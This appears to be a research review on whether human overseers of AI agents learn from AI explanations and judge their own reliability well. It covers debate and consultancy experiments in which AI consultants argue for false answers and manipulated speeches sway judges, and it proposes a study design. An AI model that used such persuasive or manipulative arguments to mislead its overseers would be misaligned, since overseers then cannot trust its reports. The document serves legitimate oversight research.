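An overseer's self-knowledge may not be evidence of learning, because it can come from the agent. An office manager who approves every deletion an agent proposes can be well calibrated just by knowing how often the agent is right. If she also copies the agent's confidence each time, and the agent's AUROC2 is 0.89, hers will be 0.89 too. To find out whether any of that self-knowledge is her own, researchers would have to test her on cases she judges without the agent.

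### Attempts to repair self-knowledge

In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, immediate feedback reduced the influence of the AI's confidence but did not remove it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), Fernandes and colleagues paid people to assess themselves accurately, but this did not make their estimates more accurate.

Maier and colleagues tested a different kind of feedback. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised fraction arithmetic on ten problems and then took a six-question test without help. During practice, most could use an assistant that ran on GPT-OSS-120B and gave hints by default and full answers only on request. After each practice problem, some also read a short note, written by the same model, about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about the way they worked.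 Others earned fewer points for correct answers if they had asked for more help. Another group got both the notes and the points penalty, and a control group practised without AI.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.75 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 0.70 |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.75 |
| AI and fewer points for help | 15% | 58% | 0.76 |
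| AI and both | 10% | 64% | 0.72 |

The feedback reduced requests for full answers and raised test scores by about five percentage points. The gain was significant in the planned one-sided test, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes zero. People who got feedback did about as well as people who never had an AI, so the feedback may have prevented some harm without adding anything beyond ordinary practice.

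The feedback did not measurably improve self-knowledge. The differences in AUROC2 are small enough to be due to chance. But the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement, because each person answered only six test questions. Of the 704 people, 303 got all six questions right or all six wrong, which leaves their AUROC2 undefined. Among the rest, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the feedback and AI-only groups is about ±0.09, nearly twice the difference itself.

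The participants also forecast their test scores, and on average every group forecast too low, by between half a question and one question out of six. Fernandes and colleagues found that people overestimated their scores, but their participants were judging a score they had already achieved with ChatGPT. The participants here were predicting how they would do on a test without help, after seeing the correct answer to every practice problem. Working with an AI evidently doesn't inflate every kind of self-assessment, and it didn't inflate the forecast of unaided performance, which is the estimate that matters for knowledge transfer.

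The notes described only how people had used the assistant and deliberately left out whether their answers were right. It is therefore not surprising that the notes changed what people asked for more than how well they could spot their own errors. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the feedback improved control but left monitoring about the same.

Another approach is to make people think before the AI writes anything. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 office workers write two short professional documents with an AI. For the first document, some of them had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. This group wrote better documents than the others, both on the first task and on the second, which didn't include the extra steps. Some evidence suggested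 that they also remembered the topic better three days later.

Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and more tiring to use. The study measured writing and memory, not calibration, but it gives a reason to distrust overseers' reports of how helpful an explanation was, since people may prefer the explanations that take the least effort.

Daniela da Silva Fernandes, the lead researcher on the ChatGPT studies, suggests that an AI could ask users whether they can explain their reasoning further. Such a question could expose an overseer's illusion of explanatory depth. The experiments described above did not test her suggestion.

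### Explanations that help and explanations that reassure

An explanation improves an overseer's self-knowledge only if it affects their confidence differently when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Most fluent text seems to raise confidence in both cases. The studies suggest some conditions under which explanations do better, but the studies differ too much to tell yet which condition matters most.

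The first condition is that readers can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so if ChatGPT-5 misreads the passage, a careful reader can find the mistake by checking the explanation against the passage. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check against the picture, and the explanation of an electricity forecast did not include the normal level of winter use. The studies also used different AI models, so ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

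An explanation's relevance to the overseer's question also matters. In the electricity experiments, the text described how the inputs had affected the forecast. It seemed to make the judges' confidence more accurate when the question was about those effects, but not when it was about how large the forecast error would be.

Koch proposes a third condition, that explanations should reveal differences between the reader's reasoning and the AI's. This fits the experiments with estate agents and finance workers, whose confidence fell after they saw how the AI used the data. The condition has had little testing with written explanations. An overseer would also need some reasoning of their own to compare, which is unlikely if they paste in the question and accept the first reply.

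The agent could explain the same deletion to the office manager in two ways. It could write that it used a thorough matching process and is confident that the records are duplicates, which gives her nothing to check. Or it could write that it matched records by email address alone, and that 310 of the pairs have different first names. She would then know where the agent is most likely to be wrong, and she could open a few of the 310 before she decides.

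An organisation could test its explanations with the placebo used in the electricity study. It would show overseers a mix of sound and unsound proposals, some with their own explanations and some with explanations of other proposals, similar enough that the mismatch isn't obvious. If the wrong explanations raise confidence as much as the right ones, overseers are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. If overseers notice that an explanation doesn't fit the proposal, they are at least reading it.

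## Experiments with human judges of AI consultants and debaters

Someone answering an LSAT question can check an AI's explanation against the passage, but overseers often have nothing to check an explanation against, because the AI has read records or done work they have not seen. Researchers who study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, recreate this gap in experiments. Typically they let an expert read a text, withhold it from a judge, and see whether the judge can work out the truth by listening to the expert.

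These experiments use two formats. In consultancy, one expert argues for one of two possible answers, and half the time it is the wrong one. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

The office manager who reads an agent's case for deleting customer records is in a position much like that of a judge in a consultancy experiment. The judge's task is harder than hers, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas her agent probably proposes bad deletions much less often and has no instructions to mislead her.

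### One adviser or two

Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories as the hidden text. The experts, mostly student debaters, could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations, so judges could trust the quoted words but not the argument around them. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, with calibration errors of 0.11 and 0.17 respectively.

Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to draw out the evidence that mattered. A judge who hears only one side cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding contrary evidence or none exists.

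When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with calibration errors of 0.16 and 0.17. GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, and judges of its consultancies were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI experts more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a program picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were then right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The judges also had lower Brier scores in debates, where they were underconfident.

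Brier scores and accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies. The extra variation came from consultancies in which the expert argued for the wrong answer, where some judges did much better than others. If the same is true in workplaces, how well an organisation judges the advice of a single AI adviser depends heavily on which overseer gets the case.

### Judges who already have an opinion

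Judges of an unfamiliar story start close to 50%, but overseers often already have a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either a consultant or both debaters.

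| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score after | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| Sessions in which mainstream judges gave up a right answer | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Rise in confidence of mainstream judges who were wrong before and after, in points | 9.9 | 20.0 |

After a consultancy, people's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. It was also 0.10 worse than after a debate. Lower accuracy explains 0.03 of that difference, because the uncertainty term of the score, which depends only on how often people are right, is 0.24 for the consultancies and 0.21 for the debates. The rest arose because people's confidence matched their accuracy less well after consultancies.

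Both scores probably make the judges look worse than they were, because some judges rated their confidence at 40 or lower on a scale from 0 to 100, presumably to mean that they were guessing. This affects both formats, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either score alone.

In 140 consultancies, GPT-4o argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the true one, and only 49% of those judges kept their answer. Judges who started with the right answer mostly kept it after a debate. Among those who started with the right answer but low confidence, 12% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 41% after a consultancy.

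### How much a confident verdict is worth

To test whether confidence shows which verdicts to check, Khan and colleagues discarded every judgement below 75% confidence in one version of their debates. The remaining judgements covered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time.

Debate judges were right about 88% of the time overall, so roughly 12 of every 100 judgements were wrong. Khan and colleagues kept 65 of every 100 judgements, of which about four were wrong, and discarded the other 35, of which about eight were wrong. If the judges had passed every case they doubted to someone else, they would have handed over about a third of the cases, including about two-thirds of the ones they got wrong.

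Michael and colleagues' results are less encouraging at high confidence. Judges of human debates who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, only four points more than debate judges overall. Some of the questions were faulty or open to argument, and the researchers estimate that even a very good judge would have been right only about 92.5% of the time. But overseers can't count on faultless cases either. With the costs from the earlier example, if the office manager's approvals at 95% confidence turned out well 88% of the time, each would cost her company 2.4 on average, compared with 1 for asking a colleague.

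Two papers from October 2026 give different impressions of how far to trust judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges knew less than the AI, but the researchers hid no text from them. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

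Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance, and made people more confident. After debates, the more confident judgements were more reliable:

| Judgements after debate | Right |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| Confidence of at least 75 out of 100 | 74.0% |
| Confidence of at least 85 out of 100 | 75.0% |

Judges reported confidence of 85 or more in 27.6% of the judgements, so the other 72.4% were right about 56% of the time. Confidence helped to separate better judgements from worse ones, but it was too high to take at face value. An overseer who had to be 80% sure before acting would have acted on the 85s and 90s and been wrong a quarter of the time.

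In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective mystery, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement, choosing the true side as often as the false one. Both sides still had to keep to the facts of the story.

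The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only altered debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so an ordinary persuasive speech may have a smaller effect.

Only 30% of people correctly identified the side that used manipulative techniques. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so some people may have found fault with a side because they had already decided against it.

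Overseers who don't notice a manipulation have no reason to lower their confidence. If the manipulation makes a false account feel well supported, their most confident verdicts could even be their least accurate. Carro and colleagues' result therefore shows that confidence can be informative when both sides argue straightforwardly, but overseers cannot always count on that.

### Why the trials differ

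The five trials differ in too many ways to say for certain why some judges did better. The table lists the differences that seem most important. The last number is the average of two groups, described below.

| Trial | Judges | Debates per judge | What judges had to go on | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly trained debaters | Many | Marked quotations | 84% |
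| Khan and colleagues | 21 people, chosen from 30 | Many | Marked quotations | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people recruited online | 9 on average | Cited sources | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People recruited online | 1 | The debaters' arguments | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 people recruited online | 1 | The debaters' accounts of the story | About 52% |

Judges did best when they could rely on some of the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when debaters could only argue and better when debaters could only quote. Marked quotations limit what a dishonest expert can invent. In the detective stories, both sides worked from the same facts but disagreed about their meaning, so a marked quotation would have settled less. Even there, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other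 reasons. That may be because careful readers both notice physical evidence and judge well.

Experience probably matters too. Khan and colleagues dropped nine of their 30 recruits after a trial period, based on how well they agreed with other judges and explained their answers. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every session, so the judges could learn when they were too sure. People who judge a single debate can't learn this way. Most overseers at work are in between, since they see many proposals but may never find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

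The studies also rewarded judges differently. Michael and colleagues ranked judges by a score that favours honest probabilities. Liu and colleagues paid 50 cents extra for a correct verdict, which gave judges a reason to find the culprit but not to think hard about their confidence. They also measured confidence on a seven-point scale, so the ratings cannot be scored for calibration.

Another weakness is that Liu and colleagues used only four stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a larger difference than the manipulation made. But the speaking order never changed within a story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

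### Using the debate on another question

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges could apply what they had read in a debate to a question it did not cover. For example, judges might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about a crash in 2000. The debate and the question both depended on whether supersonic passenger flights had ever become a real business.

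Judges were right on 58.4% of these related questions, and 57.6% of judges were right about the question under debate. Of the five trials, this one comes closest to testing for transferred knowledge. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance. The debaters also had to argue consistently with a general position on the topic, which would have made it easier for judges to carry the conclusion over to the related questions.

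### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to do some of the judging. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies, both below the human figures. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge, while people were underconfident in the same debates. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, with more than 98% confidence both times. Keeping only its most confident judgements therefore did little to improve its accuracy in consultancies. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and newer models may be better calibrated.

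Rahman and colleagues found that, after a debate, GPT-4o judged COVID-19 claims about as accurately as people did (69.8% and 70.1%). Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told it to play a particular participant, with that person's background and beliefs, and told the debaters about this persona.

Carro and colleagues tried a wider range of models. These are the results for models that judged debates without being told to hold a particular belief.

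| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate, which also exposed them to a well-argued case for the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) similarly found that debate gave little advantage over asking the judge directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

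The researchers also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels. Outnumbered judges often changed their answers. Those who were right did so 29% of the time and those who were wrong 21% of the time, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. The difference could be chance, and the wrong beliefs came from the researchers' instructions, which some models may have followed more persistently than others. Still, a panel of similar AI judges is a poor replacement for a judge who can tell when to keep an answer that others reject.

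### A verdict every time

None of the five trials let judges refuse to decide or pass the case to someone better informed. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, confidence in the chosen answer ranged from 55% to 95%, so judges apparently could not record a pure guess. The trials therefore measure judges' confidence but provide little evidence about whether judges would use it well.

Discarding the judgements that judges were unsure of afterwards shows only what they could have gained by deferring. At the earlier payoffs (1 point for a right judgement, −4 for a wrong one, 0 for asking), Khan and colleagues' judges would earn about 40 points per 100 debates by deciding every debate, and about 45 by deciding only those in which they were at least 75% confident. Real overseers might do worse, since people in the dot experiment varied widely in how often they asked for advice.

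In some trials, judges could ask for more information, but only from the experts. Khan and colleagues let some judges question the debaters between rounds, and these judges were as accurate as those who just read a finished debate. The researchers had expected questions to steer the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about. Questions may not have helped partly because most mistakes in debates came from the honest side's poor choice of quotations, which a judge who has not read the story can hardly correct.

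Michael and colleagues came closest to testing how judges use their confidence, because their judges decided when to stop. Each extra round cost 0.05 points. The researchers measured how far an average round moved judges towards the right answer, in the same units as the score:

| Human experts | Gain per round | Rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.09 | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy | 0.01 | 4.0 | −1.24 |

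A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped immediately would have scored −1. On average, judges improved on that score with debate but not with consultancy, yet they sat through more rounds of consultancy. They may have kept hoping that the next question would expose the consultant, but they did not recognise that they were learning almost nothing. Under the logarithmic score, a few confident mistakes could have pulled the average down.

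Some judges ended debates too soon. A quarter of the mistakes came from judges who decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Another 8% came from judges who changed their minds and ended the debate before anyone could challenge their new reasoning. Together these mistakes amount to only about eight debates. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round in both situations. An organisation could apply the same rule to an overseer who has just been talked into approving something.

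## What better self-knowledge shows about transferred knowledge

Suppose the office manager and her colleagues read an AI agent's explanations for a month, and afterwards their confidence better predicts when they are wrong. The explanations may have taught them something about duplicate records, but self-knowledge can improve for other reasons, some of which involve no learning about the cases.

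### Four possible results

An explanation may make overseers right more often, improve their self-knowledge, do both, or do neither. The table gives one experiment for each case.

| | Self-knowledge improved | Self-knowledge did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Right more often | COVID-19 claims after a debate (Rahman and colleagues) | LSAT problems with ChatGPT (Fernandes and colleagues) |
| Not right more often | Apartment prices after seeing charts (*Knowing (Not) to Know*) | COVID-19 claims after a consultancy (Rahman and colleagues) |

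After the debates run by Rahman and colleagues, judges were right more often and their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231. Higher accuracy explains 0.023 of that improvement, and the other 0.018 came from confidence that matched accuracy better. After the consultancies, accuracy hardly changed but the Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, almost entirely because judges' confidence matched their accuracy less well.

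The people using ChatGPT solved more problems than people without it, but they still overestimated their scores. The estate agents became less overconfident but no better at pricing apartments.

Only the estate agents gave their answers without the AI's help. Everyone else answered with the AI at hand or straight after it had argued about the same question. The most convincing evidence of knowledge transfer would be that people who read an explanation improve more in both accuracy and self-knowledge on new cases, without the AI, than people who read none. No published experiment with explanations seems to have found this. The fractions trial by Maier and colleagues came closest, but it tested feedback rather than explanations and found no clear gain in self-knowledge.

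### Better calibration without learning about the cases

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how people's calibration can improve when they have learned nothing extra about individual cases. Three hundred novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and stated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that is a sign of cancer when there are too many. They judged 100 cells, seeing the right answer after each, then 100 cells with predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new cells without the answers or the AI.

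Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over four-fifths of the cells. A comparison group saw only whether the AI classified each cell as a blast. The table compares the first phase with the last, using the reliability term of the Brier score as the calibration error.

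| What people saw from the AI | Calibration error at first | Change | Accuracy at first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 | −0.020 | 70.3% | +3.8 points |
| Corrected, confident probabilities | 0.062 | about 0 | 69.2% | +3.0 points |
| Verdicts only | 0.067 | about 0 | 67.3% | +2.6 points |

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in every group, so seeing the cautious probabilities made people's estimates less extreme rather than making people better at recognising blasts. Going by the average fitted curves, when people who saw them said 90%, the cell was a blast roughly 68% of the time in the first phase and roughly 77% in the last.

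The researchers then checked whether people had also learned which cells to be unsure about. For each person, they fitted a curve that converts stated probabilities into actual frequencies, and replaced each answer with the frequency it corresponds to. If someone has only moved all their answers towards 50%, the curve reverses the move and the converted answers look the same as before, but if they have learned to tell clear cells from doubtful ones, the converted answers spread out more. The spread grew only slightly, and about equally in all three groups, including the group that had seen no probabilities.

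The researchers added this comparison late and judged it by eye from a graph. But it is consistent with the resolution term, which did not improve reliably more in the group with cautious probabilities than in the others. People picked up the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells warranted it.

### Accuracy that belongs to the AI

Higher accuracy is weak evidence of learning if the AI is still there to help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to Koch's summary of the results for 994 students, those with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice sessions, and those with a version designed for tutoring did 127% better. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than students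 who never had it. Bastani and colleagues found that students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch". The tutoring version's safeguards largely prevented the later harm, but this was a far smaller benefit than the practice scores suggested.

Overseers' self-knowledge can likewise depend on the AI. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people benefited from an AI's informative confidence, but they would lose that benefit without the AI.

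Explanations can still teach people something. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) measured learning separately from how much the AI's help improved immediate decisions. Participants who received an explanation without a recommendation, and so had to reach the decision themselves, scored 0.34 on learning, compared with 0.14 for those who received only minimal feedback. A replication with 270 people supported the result.

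People can also learn without becoming better at noticing their mistakes. Zizlsperger, Kümmel and Haarmeier (2016), in *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, trained people to perceive visual motion. Their skill and confidence increased, but their metacognitive sensitivity did not. So an overseer whose self-knowledge stays the same may still have learned a lot.

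### How far a gain should change our minds

A gain in self-knowledge is evidence of transfer only if such gains are more common after explanations that transfer knowledge than after those that don't. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that 50 of 100 explanations transfer knowledge, and that self-knowledge improves after 30 of those 50 (60%) and after 20 of the other 50 (40%). Of the 50 explanations followed by an improvement in self-knowledge, 30 transferred knowledge. Someone who was 50% sure that an explanation had transferred knowledge should therefore be only 60% sure after seeing self-knowledge improve.

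If only 10% of the explanations that transferred nothing were followed by a gain, there would be 5 such gains instead of 20. Then 30 of the 35 gains would follow a transfer of knowledge, so a gain should raise belief that knowledge was transferred to 86%.

Statisticians summarise evidence like this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a gain with transfer / chance of a gain without transfer

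odds of transfer after seeing a gain = odds before × likelihood ratio

The ratio is 60/40 = 1.5 in the weaker case and 60/10 = 6 in the stronger one. The effect on belief also depends on how plausible transfer was beforehand:

| Belief in transfer before the trial | After a gain, if 40% of useless explanations produce one | After a gain, if 10% of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% |
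| 80% | 86% | 96% |

A trial that finds no gain is weak evidence against knowledge transfer. Starting from 50%, belief in transfer should fall to 40% in the weaker case and 31% in the stronger one.

The calculation also shows why researchers should put more effort into ruling out other causes of a gain than into detecting every gain. Suppose a better measure detected a gain after every explanation that transferred knowledge, instead of 60% of them, while 40% of the useless explanations still produced one. A gain would then raise belief that an explanation transferred knowledge from 50% to only 71%.

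A rise in accuracy on unaided cases would be further evidence, but a researcher can't multiply the two likelihood ratios, because AUROC2 tends to rise with skill. A rise in both is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a rise in accuracy alone.

Three experiments that improved calibration and also tested for learning give some support to the assumption of 40%, which may seem pessimistic. Two were the experiments with estate agents and finance workers in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, and the third was the one with blood cells. People in these experiments did not learn measurably more about the task than the comparison group did. Three experiments are too few to estimate a rate, and they mostly used charts and probabilities, not written reasons, but they suggest that calibration gains without transfer are common when a trial has no controls for them.

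### Other causes of a gain

At least five things can improve a measure of self-knowledge when an explanation has taught overseers nothing about the cases:

- Overseers may become less confident about everything, like the people who saw cautious probabilities for blood cells.
- They may pick up cues that a task is hard. For example, a long explanation full of exceptions might make people hesitate whatever it says. Katyal and Fleming describe a similar problem in laboratory studies, which often adjust the difficulty from one trial to the next to hold accuracy steady. Participants can use the changes in difficulty as a cue to how confident they should be, which inflates their metacognitive efficiency.
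- They may copy the AI's confidence, and it may go on influencing them after the AI is gone.
- They may use the rating scale differently. Katyal and Fleming cite studies in which higher ratings inflated the M-ratio. This makes it harder to interpret *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, in which the M-ratio rose in the 29 people who had the training and not significantly in the 32 who were the control group. The trained group's average confidence rose too, and by a much clearer margin.
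- Their skill may change, which moves AUROC2 even if they are no better at using what they know to judge themselves.

Unlike the others, a change in skill may come from the explanation. If it does, knowledge did transfer, and the accuracy score already shows it. But overseers can also improve through practice, so the comparison group needs the same amount of practice.

Difficulty cues are also partly informative. An estate agent who realises that Munich apartments are hard to price has learned something useful, though she can't price them any better. Whether this counts as transferred knowledge depends on what an overseer needs to know.

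### Whether knowing one's limits is knowledge

On one view, better self-knowledge is itself the knowledge that a deferring system needs its overseer to have. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands unfamiliar decisions to a mentor and carries out whatever the mentor chooses. The mentor can keep this safe without understanding every situation, but only by recognising the situations they don't understand and choosing something cautious. Recognising them also fits the definition of knowledge transfer. If the office manager learns from an explanation that she can't tell whether two records with the same email address belong to one person, she has learned something relevant to the deletion that she can still apply next month without the agent.

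The opposing view is that self-knowledge is only a symptom of understanding. The two usually occur together, but an organisation that rewards self-knowledge may end up with overseers who doubt everything. An overseer who always asks a colleague makes no mistakes of their own but adds nothing, because the agent could have sent every proposal to the colleague directly. If the overseer instead passes the case back to the agent that deferred to them, nobody has decided it.

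A calculation with the earlier costs (20 for a wrong approval, 1 for asking) shows where each view is right. Suppose the office manager receives 100 proposals to delete records. If she doubts them all and asks about each one, the questions cost 100. If an explanation has taught her that pairs of records with different first names are risky, she might ask about the 40 proposals that involve such pairs and approve the other 60, of which 98% are acceptable. The questions cost 40 and the wrong approvals cost 24 on average, a total of 64. Knowing which 40 to ask about saves her 36, even though she can't judge any of them herself.

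It would be odd to call her doubts a mere symptom, because she could not have chosen those 40 without knowing something about the records. The symptom view is much more convincing when the doubt applies to every record. The office manager doesn't need an explanation to learn that she is right 70% of the time, because she can work that out from her past results.

Selective doubt has limits as well. Unless someone teaches the office manager to judge pairs with different first names, she will have to keep asking about them. If no colleague can judge them either, her doubt is useful only if she has a safe default, such as hiding the records for 90 days. The disagreement therefore depends partly on the overseer's role. Selective doubt may be enough for someone who filters proposals for a specialist, but an overseer with nobody to ask needs to become more accurate.

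### A study that could separate the causes

A trial could rule out most of the other causes by giving overseers different texts to read. Everyone would first judge 100 pairs of customer records, deciding whether it is acceptable to delete one of the pair as a duplicate. The researchers would then divide them at random into four groups:

1. One group reads a real explanation of how to recognise duplicates, including the fact that couples often share an email address.
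2. Another reads only a warning that most people are too sure of their judgements about these records.
3. The third reads an empty explanation, which is as long and fluent as the real one but only describes how thorough the agent's checks are.
4. The last group reads a flawed explanation. It matches the real one except for a false claim, for instance that two customers almost never share an email address.

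The warning shows how much of any gain comes from caution alone. The empty explanation is needed because advice can raise confidence whether or not it helps. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluated claims before and after AI advice that used different rhetorical patterns. Every pattern raised their confidence, including those that did not make them more accurate.

Giving people the flawed explanation tests whether they respond to a text's content. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias. In the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, about half the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it, compared with 75% of those who began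 with the wrong answer. When the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer, 90% of judges who were right kept their answer, as did 81% of those who were wrong.

Overseers who absorb the false claim about email addresses should make more mistakes than the other groups when two customers share an address, and should be more confident in those mistakes. This would show that they had learned from the text, though what they learned was false. Overseers who notice the error should get these cases right as often as before, and may trust the rest of the explanation less. Overseers who do neither probably paid little attention to the text. The researchers would have to correct the false claim after the trial.

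#### Testing without the AI

A day later, everyone would judge 100 new pairs of records without seeing an explanation or any sign of what the agent would propose, so they could not copy the agent's confidence. Every group would have to wait the same amount of time, because people tend to judge their own learning more accurately after a delay, as Fleming and Lau point out.

The researchers could also include harder tests of transfer, such as duplicate supplier records, which the explanation never mentioned. Any gain there will probably be small. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor called LearnLM. Students tutored by LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely than students with human tutors to transfer their learning to a different topic, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4,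 so the true difference could be zero.

A trial that only compares an AI's explanation with a human expert's can find them equally effective even if neither teaches anything. *StudentBench* (2026), which measured how much students learned from AI and human tutors, avoided this problem by including a group with no tutoring. The groups that read the warning or the empty explanation serve as the comparison groups here.

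Overseers would mark their verdict and confidence on a single scale for every pair of records, including pairs they would rather skip. They would then choose whether to act on the verdict or pay a small fee to ask someone who knows the answer. As in the dot experiment, help would not always be available.

Researchers should not treat ratings of understanding or preference as evidence of transfer. Buçinca and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. People noticed more of the AI's errors when it explained itself with examples of similar meals, but they trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), the group that rated its own understanding lowest did well on the test, averaging 2.36 out of 3.

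#### How many judgements

The number of judgements a trial needs limits the kind of explanation it can test. Participants in the blood-cell experiment judged 380 cells in about 48 minutes. Each debate or consultancy about a COVID-19 claim took about 11 minutes, so 100 of them would take a person more than 18 hours. A trial of self-knowledge can therefore test one explanation of a general method, followed by many quick cases, more easily than a separate explanation for every case.

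If someone makes 20 mistakes in 100 judgements and has an AUROC2 of 0.70, the standard error of that score is about 0.06, by a standard approximation. If true scores also vary by about 0.07 from person to person, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 100 is about ±0.03, a third of the margin in the fractions trial.

#### Reading the results together

The researchers should report accuracy, AUROC2 and asking side by side, because each can be misleading on its own. In the table, "up" means a bigger improvement than in the groups that read the warning and the empty explanation.

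| Accuracy on new cases | AUROC2 on new cases | Requests for help | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | More often about wrong judgements | Overseers learned about the cases |
| Same | Up | More often about wrong judgements | They learned which cases they can't judge |
| Up | Same | No better aimed | They learned about the cases but not where they still go wrong |
| Same | Same | More often about everything | They became more cautious |
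| Same | Same | Less often about everything | The explanation reassured them |

If the researchers reported only accuracy, they could not tell selective doubt from general caution or false reassurance. Reporting only the number of questions could lead them to confuse an instructive explanation with a reassuring one. To check that a gain is more than a uniform shift, they could also apply the correction from the blood-cell experiment, which translates each person's answers into actual frequencies before comparing them.

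The two views of self-knowledge disagree most about the second row, where overseers know which cases they can't judge but are no more accurate. One more stage could help settle this. Each overseer would choose 20 new cases, read a specialist's answer to each, with reasons, and then judge another set alone. If knowing one's limits is useful knowledge, overseers who know theirs should choose more instructive cases and improve more from the same number of answers. If it is only a symptom, they should improve no more than overseers who were merely warned.
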